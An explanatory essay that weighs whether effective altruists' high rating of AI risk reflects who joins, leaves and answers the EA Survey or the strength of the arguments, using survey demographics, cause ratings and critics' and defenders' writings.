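# Do selection effects explain concern about AI risk among effective altruists?

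## The effective altruism community and the surveys that describe it

Effective altruism is a social movement whose members try to find the most effective ways to do good and then devote money or years of work to them. It formed around 2010 from several groups. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, compared aid charities by the good they did per dollar. In Oxford, Giving What We Can asked people to pledge a tenth of their income to charity, and 80,000 Hours gave career advice. Many early members came from LessWrong, an online forum about human reasoning where writers were already discussing the dangers of advanced AI.

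Members disagree about which problems should get the most money and work, and they study this question under the name "cause prioritization". They typically compare how large each problem is, how many people already work on it and how much further effort would achieve. The main candidates have been global health and poverty, animal welfare, pandemics and AI risk. AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe as severe as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In surveys of the movement, "AI risk" refers to the cause of reducing that chance.

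Effective altruists now rate AI risk among their top priorities. They also differ from the general public, being mostly male, mostly white, fairly young and highly educated. They may have become concerned about AI because the arguments persuaded them, or the community may have attracted people who were already inclined to that view. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing who the members are, and almost all of that information comes from one source.

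### How the EA Survey finds its respondents

The EA Survey is a recurring opt-in questionnaire, now run by the research group Rethink Priorities. The first round, in May 2014, reached 813 people who were willing to call themselves effective altruists (Hurford, Reese and colleagues, *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*). *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (Sleegers and Moss, 2024) invited anyone who broadly identified with effective altruism or had even a loose tie to the community. The survey took about ten minutes and was due to stay open for most of December. Respondents could share a link with friends, and one randomly chosen respondent would get $1,000 to give away.

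Organisations within the movement advertise the survey, so the sample depends on which of them promote it and who reads them. In 2022, 29% of respondents came from the EA Forum (the movement's main discussion site), 21% from 80,000 Hours, 12% through a link that another respondent had shared, and fewer than 1% from LessWrong. In 2014, LessWrong was the largest source of respondents, and the websites of GiveWell, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours did not carry the survey. Hurford and colleagues warned at the time that they had probably oversampled LessWrong readers.

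Pollsters can often correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting it. If women respond half as often as men, for example, each woman's response counts twice. But weighting requires a benchmark, such as a census, that gives the true make-up of the population, and effective altruism has no census, membership list or agreed definition of a member. In *Methodology*, Rethink Priorities estimates that there are between about 4,700 and 13,000 active members, or a few hundred thousand on the widest view. It describes the survey as a mixture of convenience sampling (asking whoever is easy to reach) and snowball sampling (letting respondents recruit others), and sees little prospect of reweighting the results to match the whole community.

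Analysts can check how much an answer varies with how respondents reached the survey. In 2020, men made up 59% of those who came through a shared link and 83% of those who had taken the previous survey and agreed to be emailed. Rethink Priorities considers that range far too wide to be a realistic margin of error, since neither group could make up nearly the whole movement. Still, the overall figure of about 70% men depends partly on how many respondents came through each channel.

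Surveying the general public does not solve the problem. When the survey team polled about 6,000 people in the United States for another purpose, around 150 plausibly knew what effective altruism was, and at most three showed signs of real involvement. A random sample would have to be enormous to include even a hundred effective altruists.

### Engagement, and the people who are probably missing

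The survey probably under-represents people with a weak tie to the movement, who are less likely to see it and less likely to spend ten minutes on it. The analysts track this with a question that offers five levels of engagement, and *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) reproduces the wording. Someone at the lowest level has heard of effective altruism but does nothing with it. Mild engagement means reading or listening to a few articles or podcasts, or spending about five hours on the 80,000 Hours website. Moderate engagement might mean regularly attending a local group's events and sometimes considering the principles in decisions about careers or donations. Considerable engagement includes attending a conference or organising a meetup. People at the top level are heavily involved, perhaps as group leaders or as staff of an organisation in the movement.

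The analysts count the top two levels as high engagement. Most of the examples on the scale are about taking part in the community, so someone who gives away a fifth of their salary every year but takes little part in the community could well fall in the middle of the scale.

*EA Survey*, Elsey and Moss's report on the 2022 cause ratings, found that about 55% of respondents were highly engaged. The share in the whole community is almost certainly lower. Informal polls that Rethink Priorities cites suggest that 30 to 50% of heavily involved audiences take the survey, but nobody has a comparable figure for less engaged members. If, for illustration, 40% of highly engaged members and 10% of the rest responded, a sample that is 55% highly engaged would come from a population that is only about 23% highly engaged. Highly engaged members give AI risk higher ratings, so the survey probably overstates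 concern about it among less engaged members.

### The membership in 2024 and how it has changed

The 2024 survey drew 2,078 respondents. Of those who gave their gender, 68.8% were men and 26.3% women. Three quarters were white and about a tenth Asian. The median age was 31. About 70% placed themselves on the left or centre left, 11.9% in the centre, and 4.5% on the right or centre right, while 7.3% identified as libertarian. Nearly half were vegan or vegetarian. Among the 1,652 people who named a university they had attended, almost 30% named one in the world's top 25.

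| Survey year | Men | White | Median age | Living in the San Francisco Bay Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 75.9% | – | 25 | about 8% |
| 2018 | 67.9% | 83.4% | 28 | – |
| 2019 | 70.2% | 80.5% | 28 | 9% |
| 2020 | 70.5% | 81.5% | 27 | 6.3% |
| 2022 | 66.2% | 78.0% | 29 | – |
| 2024 | 68.8% | 75.0% | 31 | 5.7% |

The male share fell in the first few years and has been roughly flat since 2018, while the white share has drifted down. The clearest change is in age, with the median up six years in a decade. Part of that is members getting older, but people also report joining later. The average age at first involvement is around 25 in the earlier cohorts and around 28 in the recent ones. This difference may be misleading, because Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* points out that if people who join when older are more likely to leave, the early cohorts will have lost more of them by now,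 and their remaining members will have a lower average joining age than the full cohorts did.

The university figure needs similar care. *EA Survey 2022* (Sleegers and Moss) put the share who had attended a top-25 university at 18.4%. A real increase to almost 30% in two years is hard to believe, and a different way of counting is a more likely explanation. The 2024 percentage excludes everyone who named no university, and those who answered could list up to five.

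### Where the common picture is right and where it is exaggerated

The familiar caricature of an effective altruist as a young male programmer in the San Francisco Bay Area is broadly accurate about age and gender. In 2020 about 80% of survey respondents were under 35, and women outnumbered those aged 35 or over. A large minority, about three in ten respondents, do not identify as men. The members are no longer mainly students. In 2024 just under a quarter of respondents were studying and 56.7% had full-time jobs.

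Calling effective altruists "technical" is accurate about their education but doubtful about their work. The latest breakdown by subject appears to be Rethink Charity's, from the 2019 survey. A majority of the 1,916 people who answered had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and computer science and mathematics were the most common choices. Rose uses the same data to put the share who studied one of these four fields at between 60% and 70%, compared with about 45% of Harvard undergraduates in 2015. Rethink Priorities' *Community Demographics and Characteristics* shows a similar pattern in 2018, with computer science, mathematics and philosophy as the leading subjects. These figures are old and leave out everyone who has joined the movement since.

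Jobs are more mixed. In 2020, respondents who were not students were split almost evenly between ordinary companies, companies they had joined to donate their earnings, charities inside and outside the movement, government, and think tanks or advocacy. Rethink Priorities added that software engineering was probably still over-represented within those broad groups. In 2024, the most common career strategies were research, at 18.5%, and earning to give (taking a well-paid job to fund donations), at 15%. Neither category separates technical work from other work, so the number of members who currently do technical work is unknown.

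The caricature is most wrong about the Bay Area, where few respondents live. It was the largest hub in 2014, with 49 of the 590 people who named a city. Rethink Priorities' *Geographic Distribution of EAs* puts its share of respondents at 9% in 2019, and the geography part of Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* puts it at 6.3% a year later. In *EA Survey 2024*, Elsey and Moss report 5.7% for 2024, behind London at 6.7%. The whole United States accounts for 34.4% and the United Kingdom for 13.5%, and most respondents live outside the major hubs. Elsey and Moss caution that a keen local organiser can inflate a city's count in any one year, so the exact ranking means little, though the rough size of the share is more reliable. About one respondent in eighteen lives in the Bay Area, so at most that proportion can match the full caricature.

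A count of respondents does not show how much influence the Bay Area has, because a small cluster could hold more than its share of jobs, money or prominent writers. The survey does show concentrations of committed members in some other cities. In Oxford, 72% of respondents put themselves at the top level of engagement, as did about half in London and in Washington.

### How the survey measures priorities

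Respondents see a list of causes and indicate roughly how much effective altruists should prioritize each one. The wording of the five options has stayed almost the same since 2015:

- 5: "This cause should be the top priority"
- 4: "This cause should be a near-top priority"
- 3: "This cause deserves significant resources, but less than the top priorities"
- 2: "I do not think this is a priority, but should receive some resources"
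- 1: "I do not think any resources should be devoted to this cause"

A rating on this scale is a judgement about where the movement's resources should go, not an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the danger at 2% may choose 5 because so much is at stake, while someone who puts it at 20% may choose 3 because they think nothing useful can be done. Respondents can also give their highest rating to more than one cause, and in 2022, 26% gave it to both a "longtermist" cause and a "neartermist" one. These are the analysts' labels for two clusters of answers that tend to go together. The longtermist cluster covers AI, biosecurity, nuclear and other existential risks, and the neartermist cluster covers global poverty and mental health.

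### From global poverty to AI risk

Poverty was the most popular cause in the early surveys. In 2014, when respondents could only tick the causes they supported, 579 of the 813 ticked poverty and 332 ticked AI risk. The next year's survey introduced the five-point scale. In *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*, .impact reports that 37% called poverty the top priority. Cause prioritization itself came second with 9.4%, so at most 9.4% chose AI risk.

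AI risk's average rating then rose steadily. In 2020 poverty still had the highest average of any cause, with AI risk and cause prioritization tied for second. By 2022 poverty, AI risk and biosecurity were close to equal. In 2024 AI risk and global health and poverty tied for the highest rating. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Ballan's summary of the 2024 results, reports that about 70% of respondents rated each of them a top or near-top priority. More respondents called AI risk the top priority (35%) than global health and poverty (30%).

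So poverty lost some support, but the larger change was the rise in support for AI risk. The movement is still some way from being devoted to AI. Elsey and Moss reported on a smaller survey of about 600 people from the winter of 2023–24, in which the average respondent would have given AI risk 23.2% of the movement's resources and global health and development 29.7%. The 2024 respondents divided resources among broader groups of causes, giving 35.0% to longtermist work of all kinds and 36.6% to near-term work for humans.

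That near-tie might not have held if the missing members had answered. Highly engaged respondents gave longtermist causes 38.9% and near-term human causes 29.6%, while everyone else gave them 29.7% and 45.8%. If only 23% of all members were highly engaged, as in the illustration above, and the missing members shared the views of the less engaged respondents, the averages would be about 32% and 42%. Concern about AI would still be widespread, but near-term human causes would have a clear lead.

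The upward trend in ratings of AI risk is harder to explain by how respondents were recruited. LessWrong readers were more likely than others to support work on existential risk in 2014, and their share of the sample has since fallen sharply, which should have lowered the ratings. The growth of 80,000 Hours as a recruitment channel may have had the opposite effect, because it steers many of its readers towards work on AI. The sample also shrank by about two fifths between 2022 and 2024, and nobody knows how many of the missing respondents had left the movement and how many just hadn't filled in the survey.

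### Four ways a group's average can move

An average can rise without anyone changing their mind. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* notes in its section on causes that this trend might reflect supporters of neartermist causes dropping out while supporters of longtermist causes joined. A composition effect is the part of an average, or of a change in it, that comes from the mix of people. Three processes can produce a composition effect, and a fourth changes people's minds.

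**Selection on entry** means that people who already hold a belief, or who have traits that favour it, are more likely to join. For example, a LessWrong reader who has worried about AI for years might discover effective altruism there and sign up. Among survey respondents, 31% in 2014 and 20% in 2015 had first heard of the movement through LessWrong. Arguments on LessWrong may have persuaded that reader to worry about AI, in which case selection explains why the belief is found in the movement but not why the reader holds it.

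**Differential attrition** means that members who lack the belief are more likely to leave. Sleegers and Moss illustrate this with men and women, but it applies easily to causes too. Suppose 50 people join because of AI risk and 50 because of poverty, and each year 5 of the first group and 10 of the second leave. After three years 35 and 20 remain, so the AI share has risen from 50% to 64% although nobody has changed their mind. It is difficult to check whether anything like this has happened, because people who leave do not answer surveys of members. In *Help needed surveying non-EAs*, Rethink Priorities called its information about why people stay away or leave "both limited and skewed", and set out to find up to 200 such people.

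**Persuasion after joining** means that members adopt the belief because of arguments, evidence or people they encounter in the community. For example, someone who joined to fund malaria nets goes to a reading group on AI, finds the case convincing and raises their rating of AI risk from 2 to 5. This would still count as persuasion if friends in the group had influenced them more than the reading.

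**Selection into answering the survey** changes the measured average but not the community. For example, an employee of an AI safety organisation might see the link on the EA Forum and fill in the survey, while a donor who reads one newsletter a year might never hear of it.

Separating these four requires data on the same people at two points in time, because a shift in the average between two separate samples is compatible with any of them. Just over 90% of respondents in 2022 and 2024 logged in or left an email address, which makes some tracking possible, and the survey team has used it to study political views. The share of respondents on the left fell between those two years, mostly because people changed their answer. One reader had suspected that leftists had quit, but people on the left dropped out of the sample at about the same rate as people on the centre left, 77% against 73%.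 Of the 228 who had been on the left in 2022 and answered again, 61 now chose centre left.

The four processes are distinct from self-interest, although critics of the movement sometimes conflate them. Self-interest is a matter of motive: a researcher whose salary depends on donors' fear of AI has a reason to voice that fear, regardless of why they joined or how many sceptics have left. Selection affects who belongs to the group, and it can operate even when members are sincere and have nothing to gain. Self-interest can also arise without selection, for example if someone paid the members of a randomly chosen group to worry about AI.

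## The view that membership explains the concern

The best-known early statement of this view combined two explanations, selection and self-interest. Dylan Matthews, a journalist sympathetic to effective altruism, attended the movement's main conference at Google's offices in Mountain View, California, in summer 2015. In Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), Matthews described a movement that was "very white, very male, and dominated by tech industry workers". It had begun with global poverty and was turning to AI. Matthews wrote that the computer science majors had "convinced each other" that the best way to save the world was to do computer science research. Several attendees called global poverty a "rounding error" by comparison.

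Matthews thought the movement's ideas reflected its members' "class position and interests". "Interests" is an accusation about motive, while the remark about computer science majors is a claim about membership. People with the same training find the same arguments convincing, and if they mostly talk to one another, they rarely meet anyone who doesn't. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) summarised the article as a claim about membership, in which the dominance of white male technology workers was skewing the movement's focus.

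Under this explanation, people need not be worried about AI when they join. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* quotes William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, writing in 2012 that newcomers tended to start with poverty or animal suffering, and that arguments about existential risk often convinced them later. Techdirt treats the remark as evidence of a bait-and-switch, but it fits Matthews's account equally well if the newcomers were the kind of people whom such arguments convince.

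Matthews relied on a weekend of conversations with people committed enough to attend a conference. In the movement's survey that year, poverty still ranked far above AI risk. In *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves*, Robert Wiblin, a member of the movement, also disputed the description of who first worried about AI risk.

### "Sam" and how the movement recruits him

*Doing EA Better* made a much fuller case in January 2023. It was written by about ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk. They stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers and funding. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had recently collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors, and *Doing EA Better* named its typical effective altruist "Sam".

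Sam is white, male and under 40, and he grew up in a well-off Western family. He took a degree in philosophy, economics, mathematics or computer science at a leading British or American university. He is a utilitarian, meaning he judges actions by how much well-being they produce, and he spent time on LessWrong as a teenager. Several of the authors admitted that they fit this description.

The survey figures support parts of this portrait. If gender and ethnicity are unrelated, about half of the 2024 respondents were white men. Each further detail narrows the group, and the description of Sam as a political centrist looks wrong, because most respondents placed themselves on the left or centre left.

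The authors also try to explain why the movement has so many people like Sam. They argue that employers and funders prefer inexperienced people who are "value-aligned" to outside experts, that university recruiters target students like Sam, and that 80,000 Hours, judging by its website, has little interest in people from the humanities and social sciences. They take "value-aligned" to mean accepting a set of views that includes utilitarianism and longtermism (the belief that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority). If they are right, the movement selects people for their beliefs as well as their backgrounds.

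People leaving the movement would strengthen the selection effect. According to *Doing EA Better*, experts from neglected fields often find the arguments exhausting and give up, and members repeatedly told one young recruit with a background in disaster risk reduction to switch to AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend). Critics who stay may keep quiet because a few closely connected funders control most of the money. New members get reading lists dominated by a handful of authors, so even people who change their minds by reading may have read mostly one side.

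These insiders acknowledge that some of their observations rest only on personal experience. They give no figures comparing the people who applied for jobs or grants with those who got them. They also do not call the concern mistaken. Several of them work on AI risk, and they complain that it gets so much more emphasis than other problems.

### The academic version

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp make a similar case about existential risk studies, the small academic field that investigates how humanity might go extinct or permanently lose its prospects. Both worked at main centres of the field, Cremer at Oxford and Kemp at Cambridge. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field and combines three uncommon beliefs. Transhumanists see value in humans becoming something more than human. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of well-being,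 which favours a future with enormous numbers of happy people. Strong longtermists hold that in some situations people ought to choose whatever is best for the far future.

The evidence that these beliefs are rare is incomplete. In one survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people in the wider population would accept transhumanist premises, and that an unrepresentative view can still be right.

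Cremer and Kemp (2024) make the connection to AI clearest in the later book version. They observe that the field often puts AI ahead of climate change, although researchers have far more data on climate change than on catastrophes caused by advanced AI. They think this happens because people can tell a seemingly more complete story about how AI might kill everyone. They argue that a judgement that relies so heavily on speculation will partly express the researchers' own preferences, biases and imagination. If they are right, membership can influence beliefs about AI more than beliefs about malaria, because a trial can show whether bednets save lives.

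Recent versions of this view focus more on shared habits than on demographics. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) associates effective altruism with a narrow view of human reason derived from decision theory and economics. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the AI safety community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They described close-knit networks, shared jargon and a risk of "epistemic monoculture", in which everyone comes to reason the same way. Observing one community can reveal such networks, but finding out whether the same people would have been less worried elsewhere requires a comparison group.

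### Three premises and a conclusion

Together these works supply an argument that none of them sets out in full:

1. The membership is unusual in known ways.
2. Those traits make AI risk seem more plausible or more important, whatever the evidence.
3. People with other traits who saw the same evidence would be less concerned.
4. So the community's agreement mostly reflects its membership.

The phrase "whatever the evidence" is essential because the argument works only if programming raises concern for reasons unrelated to whether AI is dangerous. If programmers worry more than nurses because they know more about how software fails, then their training has given them relevant evidence, and their extra concern does not support the argument.

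Critics have suggested several ways this could happen. One is **familiarity with computing**. *Doing EA Better* suggests that AI is the threat most interesting to people who made their fortunes in computing. It adds that members' calculations happened to favour paying philosophers and computer scientists to work on problems from their favourite science fiction. But familiarity could also reduce concern, since someone who spends all day repairing brittle software may find it hard to imagine a program taking over the world.

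Another is **distance from present suffering**. Few members have been poor, and a future existential catastrophe is one of the few disasters that could harm the rich, so it might feel more pressing to them than a disease in a distant country. The movement's history counts against this, because members were just as far from malaria in 2014, when poverty was their most popular cause, and respondents in 2024 still rated global health and poverty as highly as AI risk.

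The most developed suggestion is a taste for abstract and quantitative argument. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) reproduces a passage in which conference-goers told Matthews that even a minuscule chance of reducing AI risk was worth more than fighting poverty, because 10^52 people might live in the future. They were calculating expected value, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. An action that lowers the chance of extinction by one in 10^30 would save 10^52 × 10^−30 = 10^22 lives in expectation, over a trillion times the number of people alive today.

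Matthews replied with the example of a wizard who demands $10 to save humanity from extinction. By the same arithmetic, it is worth paying the wizard however unlikely the story is, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. People may accept the conclusion about AI if they enjoy such calculations, or reject the whole method if they distrust them.

A taste for large numbers doesn't explain why effective altruists would put AI ahead of pandemics or asteroids, because the same calculation applies to any threat of extinction. Cremer and Kemp note that defenders usually answer the Pascal's mugging objection by claiming that an AI catastrophe this century is fairly likely. For anyone who believes that, the concern rests on the estimated probability, and critics would need to show that membership in effective altruism had inflated the estimate.

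### What collective-intelligence research supports

Both *Doing EA Better* and *Democratising Risk* appeal to research on collective intelligence, or how well groups solve problems. *Doing EA Better* concludes that a group benefits from diversity along "essentially all dimensions", including culture, profession, age and style of thinking. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp rely on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability", and on the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who used the theorem to defend democracy.

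Hong and Page imagine a set of possible solutions to a problem, each with a score that everyone accepts. A problem-solver starts from one solution and improves it until they get stuck, and then a colleague takes over. No individual can reach the best solution from every starting point, but wherever the group gets stuck short of it, somebody in the available pool can improve on the group's solution.

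In a huge crowd drawn at random from this pool, with repeats allowed, the top performers will all be copies of the single best type, so they will all get stuck in the same places. A large enough random group will include every type, so somebody can always make another improvement until the group reaches the best solution. The diverse group wins largely because the assumptions guarantee that it never gets stuck and that the top performers are identical.

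In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson called Hong and Page's arguments fundamentally flawed. Álvaro Romaniega's *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) extends the criticism to Landemore and concludes that one of her results, properly applied, would support a form of rule by the knowledgeable.

Even a flawless version of the theorem would apply poorly to AI risk. Hong and Page assume that problem-solvers agree on what counts as a better solution and recognise one when they see it. Effective altruists and their critics often disagree about values, and nobody can look up the correct probability of an AI catastrophe. The theorem also concerns differences in method. In *Making the Difference*, Page attributes the benefits to people with "diverse tools", and a group could vary in gender and ethnicity while all its members used the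 same tools.

Page claims similar benefits for prediction, where a simpler result holds for any set of numerical forecasts:

(error of the group's average)² = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their forecasts

Suppose the correct answer is 10%. Three like-minded forecasters say 18%, 20% and 22%, so their average is ten points too high. Three others say 2%, 6% and 28%. Their individual forecasts are worse, with an average squared error of about 135 against 103, but their errors partly cancel out, so their average of 12% is only two points too high.

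The critics are right that effective altruists who all reason alike cannot count on their individual errors to cancel out. A homogeneous group is more likely to share an error, but that error could be to underrate AI risk. Like-minded forecasters could just as easily have all given low estimates, such as 1%, 2% and 3%.

In a comment on *Doing EA Better*, John Halstead cited research suggesting that group performance depends mainly on members' individual intelligence and not on things like gender diversity. He added that people who praise diversity of every kind seldom ask for more religious fundamentalists. The 
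claim that every kind of diversity helps a group does go beyond the evidence, but a narrower claim is more plausible. In *Getting it right* (2026), part of a series on what effective altruists do well, David Thorstad quotes Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who write that group discussion polarises people who already think alike and typically helps people who have different ideas and a common goal. Matthews described something like this polarisation at Google, although a group of sceptics could also polarise and dismiss a real danger.

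### What would refute each premise

A complete membership list would refute the claim that members are unusual if it showed ordinary proportions of men, graduates and young people, but the surveys make that result very unlikely. The surveys provide much less evidence about members' taste for abstract argument. Recent versions of the view depend most on that trait, so they would lose their main support if members reasoned much like other graduates.

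The claim that these traits raise concern would fail if people with them were no more worried than people without them. Researchers can compare programmers with teachers inside the movement, but teachers who join may differ from other teachers. If there were no difference in the general population either, that would be much stronger evidence against the claim.

Testing whether other people would be less concerned by the same evidence requires an experiment. Researchers could give a random sample of the public the arguments and objections that members have seen, and enough time to consider them. If these people became as concerned as members, the premise would be false. Existing disagreements are a poor substitute, because many unconcerned people have never heard the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that only 21%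 had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AIs are likely to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as their own survival, whatever their final goals. The experts who worried least were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning about these ideas might increase concern, but people who are already worried may also be more likely to read about them.

The conclusion attributes *most* of the agreement to membership, so it also depends on the size of the effect. In 2024, 35% of survey respondents called AI risk the top priority. If reweighting the respondents to match the general public's mix of traits lowered that figure to 30%, those traits would account for only a seventh of it, whereas a drop to 10% would mean they accounted for most of it.

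The trend over time is a problem for the view. Ratings of AI risk have kept rising since 2018, although the share of men has barely changed and the share of white respondents has fallen, so those demographics cannot explain the rise by themselves. A defender could reply that some unmeasured trait has become more common, or that the same receptive people have now heard more about AI. But if the second reply is right, the arguments and evidence explain part of the rise.

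## The view that arguments persuaded the members

The rival explanation is that effective altruists worry about AI because they came across good arguments for worrying. Robert Wiblin gave this view its fullest early statement in *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves* (December 2015), a reply to Matthews's remark that computer science majors had convinced each other to save the world with computer science. Wiblin understood how someone at a distance could get that impression but called it inaccurate, arguing that concern about AI spread because the case for it was "remarkably hard to convincingly rebut". The best version of that case was *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people might be unable to stop a machine far more capable than they are from pursuing goals that conflict with theirs.

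### Who worried first and what they stood to gain

According to Wiblin, the first people to worry were mostly mathematicians, philosophers and interdisciplinary researchers. Wiblin was studying genetics and economics at the time. Many computer scientists were persuaded later, but at first they were, if anything, harder to convince than people in related fields. Carey (2015) had made a similar point that August in *A response to Matthews on AI risk*, using three short biographies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), originally wanted to build AI and switched to making it safe. Bostrom started out in philosophy. Stuart Russell was already a professor of AI, but began to take the danger seriously only during a sabbatical.

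If this history is right, Matthews named the wrong degree. That barely weakens the broader claim about membership, and one commenter on Wiblin's post suggested replacing "CS" with "math and philosophy". Mathematicians and philosophers are no more typical of the public than programmers are, and they may be even fonder of abstract arguments. Wiblin and Carey were also describing people they knew or had read about, without counting them.

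Wiblin also disputed the motive Matthews had implied, that the belief was flattering because it let programmers be heroes. Wiblin recalled that in the early days nobody knew how to solve the problem or whether it had a solution, and most of the people who worried, including Wiblin, thought they weren't qualified to help. Many who read the arguments became anxious and despondent.

But an unpleasant belief can still attract people. It can make their lives feel important and connect them with the few others who share it. Wiblin acknowledged that people throughout history have believed they were living at a crucial moment and have usually been wrong. Despair may also have affected who stayed. If readers who felt helpless drifted away, those who remained would mostly be people who had found something to do.

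Wiblin also said that almost everyone he knew who was especially worried about AI had first expected to work on something else, such as poverty or factory farming, so they didn't need a new cause to feel useful. Another commenter added that the money in computing was in ordinary companies, so a programmer who wanted profit and glory would do better to believe in earning to give.

These observations count against self-interest as an explanation, but not against selection. Selection could also explain why people who joined because of poverty later found the case for AI risk convincing. Wiblin's sample leaves out everyone who heard the same case and kept prioritising poverty. Surveys that ask members which cause they first favoured are a better test than one person's acquaintances.

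### Whose judgement can count

Wiblin argued that Matthews's complaint would fail even if it were factually correct. Suppose the people most worried about AI were chefs, musicians and magazine copy editors. They would have no professional stake, but hardly anyone would find their concern more convincing. If a critic dismisses computer scientists as biased and chefs as uninformed, nobody's judgement can change the critic's mind. Carey had earlier complained that people working on AI risk "can't win" for the same reason. Wiblin concluded that concern among people with relevant knowledge was the strongest evidence available. The first people to notice a danger from a new technology are usually close to it, as physicists presumably were with nuclear weapons.

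This works against a critic who gives insiders no weight, but a critic can give them less weight instead. The weight should depend on how much more likely someone would be to worry if the danger were real than if it were not. Suppose 60% of computer scientists would worry if it were real, and 40% would worry even if it were not, because they find stories about powerful computers gripping. Someone who starts at even odds should then move to 60% after learning that a randomly chosen computer scientist is worried. If the figures for chefs were 22% and 20%, learning that a randomly chosen chef is worried should move the same person only to about 52%. A critic who allows for bias in this way can still learn from both. A hundred worried computer scientists would be much stronger evidence than one, unless they had all read the same book and talked mainly to each other.

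Commenters on *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves* disagreed about which way the bias runs. One said that researchers in any field tend to think their field is hugely significant, and that their claims all sound alike to outsiders. Another thought that publicising AI risk went against the interests of many people in the technology industry. Both could be right, because computer scientists give very little evidence when they call computing important, but warning that computing could cause a disaster is less convenient for them.

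The reader who was unimpressed by experts also rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons, saying that officials had not believed in the bomb until a few months before Hiroshima. That is an exaggeration, since the United States had been running a huge programme to build one since 1942. A better objection is that people easily remember the experts whose warnings came true and forget the others.

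Wiblin's reply also contains a tension. If computer scientists were slow to worry, the early believers were not relying on the judgement of the people closest to the technology. Wiblin avoids the problem by counting philosophers, mathematicians and brain scientists as relevant experts too, which is reasonable because the case for AI risk draws on all of their fields. But this is an argument for listening to experts, and the concern of other members adds little to the experts' judgement unless those members have checked the reasoning themselves.

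### How hard the arguments were to rebut

Arguments can seem strong because nobody capable of refuting them has tried. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"* says that the case for AI risk unfortunately had no good critics. Prominent machine learning researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun thought the arguments were so obviously wrong that they did little more than say so. The lack of rebuttals is therefore only weak evidence that the arguments are sound.

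Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined the classic arguments for AI risk closely. By 2020 he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling, though he still considered AI safety a high priority. 80,000 Hours' *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* reports his view that the arguments had received too little scrutiny, given the millions of dollars and the many career changes they had motivated.

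In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel recalled that a few years earlier many longtermists had thought the risk from AI was very high and the existing criticisms were weak. Some had wondered whether advanced AI would arrive before a new student could finish a doctorate in machine learning. Views had since softened, but many of the arguments that softened them could have been made more than a decade earlier, and some had been. Garfinkel felt that "something went wrong, epistemically" in how people had formed their beliefs, and thought that members had deferred to each other too much. He acknowledged that the newer, calmer views might be the mistaken ones. Rapid AI progress since 2020 makes that more likely, at least about timing.

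Another researcher replied that the earlier mood had not been so uniform, but remembered people in 2016 and 2017 poring over cryptic second-hand remarks from some presumed authority. The researcher thought that few people had changed their minds and that younger people trained in machine learning had brought milder views with them. If so, a composition effect had *reduced* the average level of concern. Rohin Shah, one of the younger researchers, objected that he and several others had not been trained in machine learning when they chose their approach. They had taken up machine learning because they disagreed with MIRI's approach. People's training can therefore be linked to their opinions because their opinions led them to the training.

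### Trusting the arithmetic

On his blog, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and well-known LessWrong writer, defended the movement's style of reasoning. Matthews had objected that nobody could tell whether a $1,000 donation to an AI charity would reduce the chance of extinction by 10^−17 or by 10^−66. With 10^52 future lives at stake, the donation would be extremely valuable in the first case and worthless in the second.

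Scott Alexander's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) replies that 10^−66 is not a believable probability for anything. Alexander imagined a tornado, a meteorite and a terrorist bomb all striking the same researcher, who had just won the lottery twice in a row, on the day of an exactly tied presidential election between Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders. He roughly calculated that this combination was ten times more likely than 10^−66.

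Alexander showed that critics can't avoid the calculation by assuming a probability as small as they like, but he did not show that the true probability is high enough to justify working on AI. Carey addressed that more directly, arguing that the uncertainty Matthews had described should lead people to choose a probability much closer to 50% than to one in a quadrillion. That is a fair argument about whether AI will be dangerous, but the chance that a particular donation will prevent a disaster could still be tiny. Carey and Alexander added that the people working on AI risk did not rely on Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky had invented the problem as an unsolved puzzle, and MIRI had disowned that kind of argument years before.

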